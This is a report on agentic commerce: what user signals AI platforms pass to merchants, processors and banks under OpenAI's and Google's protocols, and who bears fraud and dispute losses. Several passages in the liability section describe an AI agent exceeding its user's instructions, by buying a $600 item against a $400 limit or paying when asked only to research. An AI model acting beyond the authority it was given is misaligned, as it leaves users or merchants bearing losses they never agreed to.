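# Sharing user signals with third parties when an AI platform acts in between

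## What changes when an AI platform stands between user and merchant

AI assistants can now buy things for their users. A person tells the assistant what they want, the assistant finds a product, and software places the order with the shop. Retailers and payment companies call this agentic commerce, after "agent," their word for AI software that acts on someone's behalf instead of only answering questions. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), and many of them use it to decide what to buy. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting agents pay as well, at first for a limited group of US subscribers.

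Online shops judge an order partly by the visit that produced it, using signals such as where the connection comes from, what kind of computer is being used, and how the person types. When an assistant does the buying, the company that runs it (the AI platform) observes those signals, and the shop sees mainly the platform's request. But if a thief gives the assistant a stolen card, the shop or a bank may still lose the money. The assistant can also harm people who sell nothing and never dealt with the platform. An affected third party is anyone outside the platform and its user who bears a risk from what the assistant does.

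### What a shop can normally observe

Session signals are data about one visit, such as the start time, the pages opened and the IP address, which identifies an internet connection and indicates its rough location. Device signals describe the machine. They include browser type, screen size, time zone, and the "fingerprint" a site can build from many such details to recognise the machine again. Behavioural signals describe how someone acts, such as their typing rhythm, mouse movements and past purchases.

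Fraud systems get most of their value from comparing signals, since one signal alone proves little. In *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data*, Riskified, which sells fraud detection to merchants, gives the example of checking a device's time zone against the country of its IP address. A laptop set to Tokyo time on an Ohio connection may belong to a traveller or to someone hiding their location. Riskified calls all such data about the visit "interaction data". It also uses customer data (email, name, address, phone) to check whether the customer has dealt with the shop before, and order data to check whether the goods are the kind fraudsters prefer.

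Several businesses then handle the payment. The merchant of record is the business legally responsible for the sale, including refunds and disputes. The *Glossary* of the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases through agents, gives that role to the seller. The seller's payment processor takes the card details and sends the charge over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. If the cardholder disputes the payment, the issuer can reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The merchant can fight a chargeback with evidence that the cardholder authorised the purchase. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) how a merchant would produce such evidence when an agent started the payment instead of the cardholder. It expects merchants without an accepted form of proof to fall back on their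 existing fraud controls, which tend to block agents.

### One $400 order, placed two ways

Suppose a person buys a $400 coffee machine on the shop's own website, using a laptop at home.

While the person compares models, the shop's server logs the IP address, the time and each page visited. A script in the page reads the laptop's screen size, fonts and time zone, and can record pointer movements and keystrokes. No AI platform is involved, and the card network and the issuer have received no information yet. At checkout the person types a name, an email address, a delivery address and a card number. The merchant can compare the contact details with past orders. The processor gets the card number, often through its own payment form, whose script can also examine the laptop. The merchant, or a fraud vendor working for it, combines these signals into a risk score, a number or label for how likely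 the order is to be fraudulent.

If the score is acceptable, the charge goes to the card network and the issuer, which see the card number, amount, merchant and time. The issuer can also compare the charge with the cardholder's whole spending history, which nobody else in the chain has. Some merchants add 3D Secure, a protocol that lets the issuer authenticate the cardholder during an online payment and also gives it some device data. By then, the user has seen the shop's own pages, terms and total.

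Now the same person asks ChatGPT for a coffee machine costing up to $400 and buys it without leaving the chat. *Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI's developer documentation, describes the purchase as follows.

1. The person chooses. OpenAI can observe the conversation, the connection, the device and the account's history. The merchant sees no visit at all, because ChatGPT draws the product details from a catalogue file that the merchant supplied earlier. The user sees what ChatGPT displays.
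2. OpenAI's servers ask the merchant to open a checkout, naming the item and, once the user has given it, the delivery address. The merchant replies with tax, shipping and a total. The request comes from OpenAI's own IP addresses, which OpenAI tells merchants to let through their defences.
3. The person presses the button to buy. OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's processor, with some risk signals of its own, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a token, a stand-in for the card that works once, for this purchase.
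4. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant along with the buyer's name and email. The merchant accepts or declines the order and charges the token through its processor. The network and the issuer see a charge from that merchant, much as before, and the merchant's name appears on the card statement.

The merchant remains the merchant of record and handles refunds and chargebacks, so it makes the same decision as in an ordinary purchase and is still responsible for it. It has the customer and order data, but nearly all the interaction data stays with OpenAI. A rule meant to compare the buyer's location with the delivery address can now compare only a data centre's location with that address.

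Riskified tried something close to this comparison at a real merchant. According to The Paypers, a payments trade outlet, the first test order went through with no extra identity check. Riskified then placed a second order through the same merchant's ordinary online storefront, and the merchant declined it and blocked the account. This was one test at one merchant, run by a company that sells fraud tools, so it doesn't show how often the two paths lead to different decisions.

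Vendors disagree about how much the merchant has lost. *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer*, from the fraud-prevention company SEON, argues that most classic fraud signals survive because they belong to the customer, not the visit. A three-day-old email address and a throwaway phone number are as alarming at a $400 agent checkout as when a person types them in. This is right about email, which OpenAI passes on, and about phone numbers when the buyer gives one. But SEON also counts device history and IP risk among the signals that survive, and neither reaches the merchant in the purchase above. Issuers lose some visibility too, according to *Rethinking Fraud Prevention for Agentic Commerce*, from another vendor, Sardine, because they rely on much the same evidence of identity, behaviour and intent.

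Buying inside the chat is no longer OpenAI's main plan. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (March 2026), OpenAI conceded that the first version of its Instant Checkout had been too inflexible and let merchants use their own checkouts instead. People buying from merchants on Shopify, a platform that hosts online stores, now complete their purchase on the merchant's store in a browser inside the app. The information a merchant can see therefore depends a good deal on how the agent or person reaches the store.

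### Three routes to a seller

The order in the chat went through a checkout interface built for agents, in which the platform's servers exchange structured messages with the merchant's servers and nobody opens a web page. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* recommends this design because agents that work through web pages run into bot defences and break when a page's layout changes. Other agents do use web pages, through either a cloud browser on the AI platform's machines or a local browser on the user's device. In a local browser, the agent is either an extension or an assistant built into the browser.

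*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) measures what a website can learn from agents in both kinds of browser. The researchers built a dummy site that recorded what each visitor's browser exposed, then ran seven agents through 1,000 trials each, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

The cloud agents showed the site a remote machine instead of the user's own. ChatGPT Agent always had 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, whether it presented itself as a Linux computer or a Mac. Manus, another cloud agent, kept its clock on universal time. Across all trials, ChatGPT Agent produced seven distinct fingerprints and Manus five, while the 56 students produced 57. Thousands of customers of one platform may therefore look to a merchant like the same few computers. Most of the local agents showed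 the real machine, including its screen size, but one, Skyvern, gave New York as its time zone on a laptop set to Los Angeles time.

None of the seven agents behaved like a person. Their pointers appeared at each spot they clicked without moving across the page. Several agents pasted or inserted whole blocks of text, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys. A classifier trained on behaviour distinguished the agents from the students, and from one another, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.999, compared with 0.82 for browser fingerprints alone. On a task that was not in the training data, the behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, so the 0.999 figure overstates how well the method works on new tasks.

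Even perfect detection of agents would not show a fraud team whether the person who gave the instruction owns the card. An agent's way of typing shows that software is filling in the form, but the agent would type the same way for a thief.

| Signal | Checkout interface | Cloud browser | Local browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The platform's | The remote machine's | The user's |
| Pages opened | None, as there is no visit | The agent's visit | The agent's visit |
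| Device | At most a short label for the app | The remote machine | Usually the user's own |
| Typing and pointer | None | The agent's | The agent's |
| Name, email, address | The platform sends them | The agent enters them | The agent enters them, or the user's account supplies them |

Some arrangements mix the routes. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) describes tools that let a browser agent update a shopper's checkout directly and place the order once the buyer confirms. ChatGPT Wallet has agents pay at the merchant's existing checkout. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items and total and approves with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check, and the card network then issues a substitute card number. A fingerprint is much better evidence of consent than any typing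 pattern. Even so, the merchant's fraud software may refuse the order, and OpenAI is asking sites to recognise its agents by their signed requests.

Such signatures help only with agents that identify themselves, and even those agents cannot always read a merchant's site. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchant sites with two automated clients that openly identified themselves. Neither client could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). Among the 35 travel sites, the share was 43%.

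A local browser can avoid the problem by not disclosing that an agent is at work, and in the one case to reach a US federal appeals court, the judges declined to stop this for now. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose assistant placed orders inside customers' Amazon accounts. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that the dispute centred on Perplexity's choice not to disclose the agent. According to 杨 (2026), in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the appeals court examined an assistant that runs in the user's browser and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions and never contact Amazon's. A lower court had issued a preliminary ban on Perplexity's agent accessing Amazon in March 2026. The appeals court lifted the ban, concluding that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the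 site. It left that ruling in place in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the lawsuit continues.

### Affected parties with a contract, and without one

A merchant's contract with its processor binds it to the card network's rules, and the issuer has contracts with the network and the cardholder. These agreements give the merchant and the issuer a place to complain, a procedure for disputes and some chance to demand better data. But either may have no agreement with the AI platform. A merchant that builds OpenAI's checkout interface deals with OpenAI directly, whereas Amazon had no such arrangement with Perplexity for Comet and went to court.

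Some people affected by an agent have no contract with anyone in the chain. An agent may copy thousands of pages from a small website, or send abusive messages to a stranger because its user told it to. The website's owner cannot file a chargeback, and the stranger may not know that an AI platform was involved, let alone which one.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with third parties. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that under this law it matters whether a third party knows whom an agent is acting for, so that they can decide whether to do business with that person. They argue that computer science has mostly modelled the agent and its user and left out everyone else. They call this gap the disclosure problem and list it separately from the "bad tool" problem, in which agents let malicious people carry out their plans faster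 and on a larger scale. Their argument concerns online commerce and fits the merchant well, but it fits the harassed stranger less well, because the stranger never chose to deal with anybody and would find it useful to know who was behind the agent mostly afterwards.

Merchants have already begun to ask for the missing data. Riskified's *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* urges retail executives to press OpenAI for the end user's IP address, behaviour, device and "much more". Sharing this data would also expose honest customers, who are the majority, and a shop could use it for purposes unrelated to fraud. So it is an open question whether an AI platform should pass on what it alone observes. If it should, the data could go only to the merchant, or also to the processor, the issuer, the owner of a scraped website and the stranger who received abusive messages. The form matters as much. The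 platform could send raw signals (the observed values), a risk score computed from them, or an attestation, which is a statement that the platform vouches for and the recipient can check. The choice could belong to the platform, to the user whose data it is, to the card networks through their rules, or to lawmakers.

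## What AI platforms pass on to merchants and banks today

AI platforms already pass on part of what they observe, but the two main standards for agent checkouts differ in what platforms send and to whom. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI built with the payment company Stripe, OpenAI sends a risk score to the merchant's payment processor. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, Google sends the merchant observed values, such as the user's IP address and time zone. Neither standard connects the issuer directly to the AI platform.

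### OpenAI's score for the processor

In the $400 coffee machine order, OpenAI sent the card details to the merchant's processor and got back a single-use token. OpenAI calls that request a delegated payment and defines each field in the 12 September 2025 version of its specification.

Most of the data OpenAI can send describes the card. It can include the card number, or a substitute number from the card network, along with the expiry date, the cardholder's name and the security code. OpenAI can also list the checks already made on the card, such as a comparison of the billing address with the bank's records, but the field for these checks doesn't include their results. An "allowance" limits the token to one charge, at one merchant, for one checkout, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time.

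The request must also contain a list of risk signals, each with a type, a score and an action. OpenAI's example of a type is card testing, in which thieves try stolen card numbers to find the ones that still work. The score is a whole number, 10 in the example, and the action is "blocked", "manual_review" or "authorized". For the coffee machine, the processor might learn that OpenAI checked for card testing, arrived at a score of 10 and let the payment go ahead.

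The score is hard to use on its own. The specification doesn't define a scale, so 10 could be out of 10 or out of 1,000, and a high number could mean danger or safety. It has no field for the evidence behind the score, such as an IP address or a device fingerprint. It also doesn't explain why a request to charge a card would arrive with the action "blocked", though the entry may describe an earlier attempt. A processor with enough ChatGPT orders could test how well the scores predict chargebacks, but it would need months of data, and OpenAI could change its scoring in the meantime.

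The request's headers, the lines that precede the main data, contain a little device information. One header gives the preferred language. Another identifies the software making the request, and OpenAI's example names ChatGPT, a macOS version and a chip type. If the two companies agree, a free-form metadata field can carry more information.

Most merchants don't receive the score. Only processors, and merchants that store card numbers themselves and meet the card industry's top tier of security rules, can take delegated payments directly from OpenAI. For everyone else, the processor replies with the token's identifier, its creation time and metadata for matching records. The processor may use the score in its own fraud model or show it to the merchant, but the specification doesn't require either.

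It is unclear how much ChatGPT shopping still runs this way. In May 2026, two months after OpenAI began steering merchants towards their own checkouts, Stripe's *Integrate the Agentic Commerce Protocol* still listed ChatGPT as an example of a compatible application. ChatGPT Wallet, which followed in November, also uses merchants' own checkouts. When a merchant's own page opens in the shopper's app, the merchant can run its usual scripts on the shopper's device and depends less on OpenAI's score, unless an agent opens the page from a remote machine.

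### The signals object

Under the 8 April 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol specification, a platform's request to a merchant can include an optional "signals" object, a labelled container for data about the buyer's circumstances. The standard defines two entries: the buyer's IP address and the user agent, which is the line of text a browser sends to identify itself and its operating system. Any company can add its own entries.

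The idea came from *EP*, a proposal that igrigorik filed as issue 153 on the project's GitHub page. Merchants had no standard place to receive such data, and no way to tell a platform which data would make them more willing to accept an order. The proposal separated whether a checkout is complete from how confident the merchant can be in approving it. An order without an email address is incomplete and cannot go through, whoever the buyer is. The coffee machine order might have a valid address and a valid card and still leave the merchant with little confidence, because the merchant doesn't know where the buyer is. Such an order can go ahead, but the merchant is more likely to demand an identity check or decline it.

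The proposal also extended the purpose of sharing signals beyond fraud. A merchant may want an IP address to stop one person from sending thousands of requests, and one of the sample messages warned platforms that stricter rate limits might apply without it. This matters even to sellers that have never had a chargeback from an agent's purchase, since automated requests cost them money even when nobody buys anything.

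In February 2026, igrigorik (2026) submitted the text of the change as pull request 203, *feat*, on the grounds that platforms stand between buyer and merchant and are therefore the "sole party able to observe the transaction environment". This is mostly true of purchases through a checkout interface. However, if the buyer enters card details in a form that a payment company embeds in the platform's app, the payment company may also be able to observe the buyer's connection. The card issuer can also observe the transaction environment if it insists on authenticating the cardholder. The merchant has to accept or decline the order without being able to observe any of this.

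Platforms must fill the signals object with what they observed directly, such as the connection's IP address, or with statements from third parties that the merchant can verify for itself. They must not include the buyer's own claims, because a thief would claim to be in whatever city matched the card.

But the rule works only if the platform is honest. The standard lets any platform that publishes a profile deal with any merchant without registering first. A merchant can check a signature to confirm which platform sent a request, but the signature doesn't show that the IP address in the request is correct. A fraudster could set up a small platform and report any address. The specification recommends that merchants keep a list of platforms they have vetted. A signal from a platform outside that list deserves little weight.

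If a signal is missing, the merchant can ask for it in its reply with either an "error" or an "info" message. An "error" message stops the checkout until the platform supplies the signal, while an "info" message is advice and lets the checkout continue. In the specification's example, the merchant requires the IP address and suggests that sending the user agent might improve the outcome.

A merchant can also go without the signal and seek reassurance elsewhere. Suppose the processor refuses the coffee machine payment until the bank has verified the cardholder. The merchant then returns the status "requires_escalation" with a link. The platform has to open the link in a window, where the shopper completes the bank's 3D Secure check, and then try the payment again. This takes time and some shoppers will give up, so a merchant would presumably prefer to receive the IP address. But it can only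 force the platform to send the address by refusing the sale.

### What the designers argued about

The first proposal's four standard signals were the IP address, the user agent, a device identifier, and JA4, a fingerprint of how a program opens an encrypted connection. The April version of the standard does not define fields for the last two, and it mentions a device identifier only as an example of a field a company might add. So a merchant that wants to know whether it has seen a device before depends on the platform to add its own version of that field.

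igrigorik wanted every signal to carry the reversed web address of whoever defined it, as in "com.google.device_timezone". A reviewer objected that companies with an existing relationship could agree on simple names between themselves. The answer was that one platform serves many merchants, which may use different fraud tools. Two tools might both have a "device id" but define it differently, or one might store JA4 as plain text and the other as a bundle of fields, and then no single message would work for both. The reviewer conceded the point but regretted the lost simplicity, and the long names became compulsory. The names also show fraud teams who is responsible for each definition.

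A more consequential argument was over whether platforms could relay statements from third parties. The draft allowed only what the platform itself had observed. A contributor who runs a verification service proposed that platforms also relay signed statements from independent verifiers, for example that a buyer has passed an identity check. The contributor argued that these already met the rule because they report what the verifier itself observed. The contributor stood to gain from the idea, but it was sound, because a merchant that can check the verifier's signature doesn't have to trust the platform. The project accepted the proposal but concluded that the rule's wording excluded such statements, so it amended the rule. The same contributor then noticed that the draft's example included a verdict and a signature but not the full text that the verifier had signed, so a merchant could not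 have checked it and would have had to trust the platform. The April version includes the whole signed statement.

The reviewer who had objected to the names also worried that the labels "risk" and "abuse", which merchants were to attach to their requests, might tell bad actors too much about what a merchant was looking for. The project later replaced both with a single label, "signal", but the reason it recorded was that the request already identifies the data being requested. A request for an IP address still reveals that the merchant cares about IP addresses. The same round of changes removed language that had made every request advisory, which allowed merchants to block a checkout.

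The specification offers less on privacy. Under it, platforms should send only signals relevant to the current transaction, and merchants should keep them no longer than the transaction requires, for instance to finalise the order or review it for fraud. "Should" marks a recommendation in the specification, so a merchant that keeps everything would still comply. Chargebacks often arrive weeks after the sale, and a merchant that deleted the IP address once the goods had shipped would have lost part of its evidence. The specification leaves merchants to decide whether a possible future dispute counts as an operational need.

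Requests under this standard can also carry advertising data in a separate "attribution" field, which identifies the campaign or link that brought the buyer and sometimes the individual click. The platform decides whether to send this field, and merchants must not treat a request differently because it is absent. Fraud teams, however, may treat a request differently when signals are absent.

### What Google sends

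Google publishes a list of the data it shares with merchants when people buy through its AI products. It says merchants can use the list to assess the risk and decide whether to proceed.

Google sends the user's IP address, country and state, and the time when the purchase began. It also sends the device type (mobile, desktop or tablet), the time zone, the browser's language, the user agent, and the height and width of the viewport (the part of the screen in which a page appears). In Google's sample message, the buyer is using a Chromebook set to Los Angeles time.

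The order adds the email address of the buyer's Google account, the delivery address with the recipient's name, the billing address and sometimes a phone number. It also includes four entries about the payment: whether the billing address matched the bank's records, whether the card's security code was correct, whether the buyer went through extra authentication, and whether this included 3D Secure. These results are useful because a thief with only a card number may fail these checks against the bank. The sample message leaves all four entries blank, so a merchant's engineers can't tell from it what a pass or a failure will look like.

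This restores much of what merchants can check on their own sites. A fraud team can again compare the buyer's time zone, IP address location and delivery address. If the coffee machine is going to Ohio but the buyer's time zone and IP address both indicate California, it may be a gift, and the team can check the other details before deciding. With OpenAI's delegated payment, the merchant can't detect this mismatch.

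Google's list contains no behavioural signals, such as typing rhythm, pointer movements or the products the person considered first. It has no identifier that would let a merchant recognise the same machine next month. It also leaves out the Google account's age and purchase history, although Google is in a position to know both, and a merchant would probably learn more from the account's age than from the size of the browser window. The list would meet about half of Riskified's demand to OpenAI for IP address, behaviour, device and "much more".

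Timing is also a limitation. The standard provides for signals on requests to browse a catalogue, fill a cart and check out, but Google sends most of them with the final call that completes the purchase. That is early enough to stop a fraudulent order, but a merchant that wants to slow down someone copying its prices gets the IP address only if that person buys something. A merchant that relies on an outside fraud vendor, or on its processor's own scoring, must also build a way to forward these fields.

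### What reaches the issuer

Under both standards, the issuer still relies mainly on the charge itself and the cardholder's past spending. It gets any other information from other parties, except when a 3D Secure check puts it in direct contact with the cardholder.

*Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says that when an agent makes a purchase, the issuer gets no meaningful IP address, device fingerprint or behavioural data, but still has to decide whether to decline payments that may be legitimate. Declining too many annoys cardholders who asked for the purchase, and the issuer may have to pay for fraud if it approves too many. The piece argues that the industry should work on identity first, because everything else depends on it.

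The card networks have begun to fill the gap with information about the agent. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes separate transaction identifiers for purchases that agents start, so that banks can apply different risk rules to those purchases. Visa also issues tokens that are each tied to one authorised agent and require the cardholder's consent. If another program tried to use such a token, the mismatch alone would be a warning sign. Under Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework*, a recognised agent enters a special token in the ordinary card fields of a merchant's checkout, so the merchant doesn't have to write new code.

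An agent marker helps an issuer interpret unusual payments, since a charge at three in the morning is less suspicious if software made it. But payments from a stolen card enrolled with a well-known agent would carry the same marker, so its value depends on how carefully somebody checked the cardholder at enrolment. EMVCo (2026), the technical body that maintains the specifications for chip cards, addresses a related problem in its draft framework of 1 September, which concentrates on how to establish that a consumer delegated a purchase to an agent, especially where the instruction has to hold over time. In those cases the user may be asleep when the agent pays, and there is no current visit from which to take an IP address.

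### What the banks want

In September 2026, six banks published joint principles for agentic commerce. They included Bank of America and Capital One, according to *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026). The British bank NatWest confirms that it worked with other global banks on "principles for trusted agentic commerce". The banks warned of new fraud, privacy and payment risks, according to *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

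The banks' central request is for an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

This is a different kind of information from the fields that Google sends. If a thief used a stolen card to buy the coffee machine, an IP address in another country would help the bank detect the fraud. But if the cardholder asked the assistant for a machine costing up to $400 and received one that cost $600, the IP address and device would look normal because the right person was there, and settling the dispute would require a record of the instruction.

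Current schemes supply parts of that record. The allowance in OpenAI's delegated payment comes closest to a statement of authority, since it names the merchant and caps the amount. But OpenAI writes it and sends it to the processor, and it doesn't include what the user asked for. The Universal Commerce Protocol has an optional extension for signed mandates, which are records of what a user authorised. The rest is split up, with the conversation held by the platform, the delivery records by the merchant and the dispute by the bank. Combining them would mean showing banks part of a private conversation, which is a problem for banks that list privacy among the risks.

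The banks may also have limited power to insist. Pizzolato notes that financial technology and payment companies were already moving ahead with their own products when the principles came out. Banks have more control over access to accounts. In October, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four of the largest US banks were letting customers' outside agents see an account but not move money on their own. An agent's card payment is harder for banks to block, because it reaches the issuer through a merchant and a network, and an agent that types the card number into an ordinary web form may leave nothing to show that an agent was involved.

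The table compares what each recipient gets under the schemes described above.

| Recipient and scheme | Session | Device | Behaviour | Scores and card checks | Evidence of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant, Agentic Commerce Protocol | None about the user | At most an app label | None | None, unless the processor shares the score | A token for one purchase |
| Processor, Agentic Commerce Protocol | None about the user | App label and language | None | Risk type, score and action; names of card checks made | Named merchant, maximum amount, expiry time |
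| Merchant, Universal Commerce Protocol (standard fields) | IP address, if sent | User agent, if sent | None | None | Signed mandate, if both sides support it |
| Merchant, Google's use of that protocol | IP address, start time, country, state | Type, time zone, language, viewport, user agent | None | Address, security code and 3D Secure results | None on Google's list |
| Issuer, either protocol | Time of the charge | Some, if 3D Secure runs | Past spending, from its own records | No score directly from the platform | With Visa, an agent marker and a token tied to one agent |

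## Who bears the loss, and what a missing signal costs

Merchants want session and device data because they pay for many of the orders that go wrong. The $400 coffee machine could cost the shop money if a thief used someone else's card, if the assistant bought a machine its user didn't want, or if the real cardholder received the machine and then denied ordering it. Banks and merchants settle these cases under card rules written before AI agents could shop, and the agent protocols leave those rules in place.

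### A stolen card

If a thief gives the assistant a stolen credit card number, US federal rules limit how much the cardholder can lose. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, part of Regulation Z and its official comments, the cardholder owes at most $50, and nothing if the thief ordered over the internet with only the details on the card. Federal law also limits losses on stolen debit cards. The card networks have voluntarily gone further and promised that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorised payments, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group.

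The issuer refunds the cardholder and then usually recovers the money from the merchant through a chargeback. Stripe's *Seller of record* explains that a merchant that loses the dispute absorbs the loss and pays a chargeback fee. The merchant has usually shipped the coffee machine by then, so it loses that as well.

The AI platform pays nothing under this arrangement. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* makes the merchant responsible for refunds and chargebacks, and the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Core Concepts* describes the selling business as typically "retaining financial liability".

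Some sellers can avoid the loss. PayPal covers eligible unauthorised payments whether a person or an AI placed the order, provided the seller can prove delivery and answers PayPal's questions on time. Card networks also move some losses to the issuer when the merchant supplies authentication data. Perplexity is the merchant of record for purchases through its Buy With Pro checkout, according to Justt's *Perplexity vs OpenAI ACP*, so it takes on the chargebacks. That puts the loss on the company that could observe the buyer's session. Justt, which sells chargeback services to merchants, points out that the original seller then no longer gets the chargebacks that would alert it to fraud or poor service.

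In the EU and the UK, a bank must generally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. It must also verify the customer's identity for many online payments, under rules called strong customer authentication. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* notes that these rules assume a person will respond to a check at the moment of payment. An agent that buys concert tickets overnight on an instruction from the week before doesn't fit that assumption.

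### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the user pays with their own US debit card, sets a limit of $400 and gets a $600 machine. The bank can probably treat the purchase as authorised, even though most people would say the user never authorised it.

Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, a payment is not "unauthorised" if the consumer gave the person who made it the card or other means of access. The official comments in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* apply this to relatives and colleagues who had permission to make payments but exceeded it. The consumer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that the person may no longer pay from the account.

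Applying the rule to software takes some interpretation, because it defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the agent is merely the user's tool, so the user made the payment. It could also argue that the AI platform is the organisation to which the user gave the card. Either argument would leave the user with the $600 charge. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* treats this question between users and their banks as largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association warns only that consumers "may" be liable for their agents' mistakes.

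A harder case is a payment by an agent whose user asked it only to research coffee machines. The comment about family members covers someone who was given both the card and authority to make payments, and this user gave no such authority. But the rule's main text excludes payments by anyone who was given the card, whether or not they had permission to spend. A user with a card saved in the assistant could therefore lose under the main text but have a reasonable argument under the comment. If a criminal had hijacked the agent, the user could point to another comment, under which payments are unauthorised if the person making them obtained the card through fraud.

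Credit cards give the user another remedy. The cardholder is still liable when a person they gave the card to exceeds their authority, but US law also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The user could therefore refuse the $600 machine and dispute the charge. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice, even though it sold exactly what the agent ordered. The shop may therefore lose the sale if the user paid by credit card, while a user who paid by debit card may lose the $600 unless the card's network or the shop's return policy offers a remedy.

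Banks and users mean different things by "authorised". The bank wants to know whether the user gave the agent access to the card, while the user cares whether the agent bought the right thing. An agent can follow every instruction and still buy the wrong thing. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets all the user's criteria but has a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags. The user never mentioned connection times. They could reasonably say that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the platform could reasonably reply that it did as asked. A human travel agent would probably have noticed the problem or phoned the customer.

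A signed mandate helps with the $600 machine, because an adjudicator can compare the price with the limit. It helps less with the flight, because no user can list every condition in advance. The first version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's standard for payments by agents, distinguishes a wrong item that the user approved, where the user's signature is on the cart, from one that the agent bought alone, where the purchase conflicts with the signed instruction. The designers expected losses to fall on users, merchants or issuers in most cases, and on the agent only when one of its own important decisions was wrong. But they left the binding rules to each payment network, and a later text of AP2 still lists accountability for a mistaken purchase as an open question.

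According to Goodwin, courts would decide a user's claim against the AI platform case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk of such disputes to the platform, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

Banks, regulators and merchants disagree over who should bear losses caused by AI agents. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift such losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). A New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs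 Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). American Express already offers eligible US cardholders some protection against errors by agents registered with it.

The Payments Association asked 100 finance and risk managers at UK online retailers who should pay when an AI agent, told only to research options, completes a £2,000 purchase. The largest group, 24%, said it depends on the circumstances and contracts. Another 21% wanted several parties to share the loss, 18% chose the AI company, 15% the payment provider, 13% the consumer and 9% the merchant. Retailers have an obvious interest in merchants not paying, and UK law has not yet settled who should.

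### A customer who disputes a genuine order

Some cardholders receive what they ordered and then tell the card issuer that they never bought it. The merchant should win this dispute, but it has to prove its case. Under Regulation Z, an issuer that decides not to charge the cardholder doesn't have to investigate, so it can refund the cardholder and leave the merchant to object.

When an issuer does investigate, the official comments suggest comparing the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending, the delivery address with their home, and the place of purchase with where they normally shop. If an agent's order is delivered to the cardholder's home, the delivery evidence is still available. But the shop can't show that the order came from the laptop the customer had used for five earlier purchases, because it didn't observe the laptop during this order. The customer's signed approval of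 the cart would be stronger evidence than the laptop, and AP2 lists it as the main evidence against such claims.

Signatures are less useful when a thief takes over a customer's account, since the thief may be able to approve the purchase. For that case, AP2 calls for analyzing the authentication signals from the session, most of which the merchant would have to get from someone else.

Customers may also regret purchases more often when an agent makes them. Goodwin warns that a customer who dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to claim that the goods were not accepted or not delivered as agreed. Merchants with too many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their payment processor. Riskified also describes a loss that never appears as a chargeback. Resellers could open many accounts to buy up limited stock, and the shop would find it hard to tell that the buyers were connected.

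| What happened | US credit card | US debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card details | The cardholder owes nothing; usually the merchant pays | The law limits the cardholder's loss and networks waive it; usually the merchant pays |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | The merchant pays if the cardholder successfully disputes the goods | Probably the cardholder, unless the network, shop or platform offers a remedy |
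| The customer falsely denied the order | The merchant pays unless it can prove the purchase | The merchant pays unless it can prove the purchase |

Agents could also change who bears the loss by choosing another way to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may use newer payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. The user would then bear more of the loss.

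### When an order is worth accepting

A merchant can work out how much fraud risk to accept. Let p be the probability that an order is fraudulent, m the merchant's margin on an honest sale, and L its loss on a fraudulent one. On average, accepting the order earns

(1 − p) × m − p × L.

This is positive when p is below m/(m + L), so the merchant should accept orders below that threshold and decline those above it.

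Suppose the shop pays $320 for the $400 coffee machine and $20 for each chargeback. An honest sale earns $80, so m is $80. If the order is fraudulent, the shop returns the $400 and loses the machine and the fee, so L is $340. The threshold is 80/420, or about 19%. The shop should accept an order with a one in six chance of fraud, because five honest sales earn $400 and one fraudulent sale loses $340.

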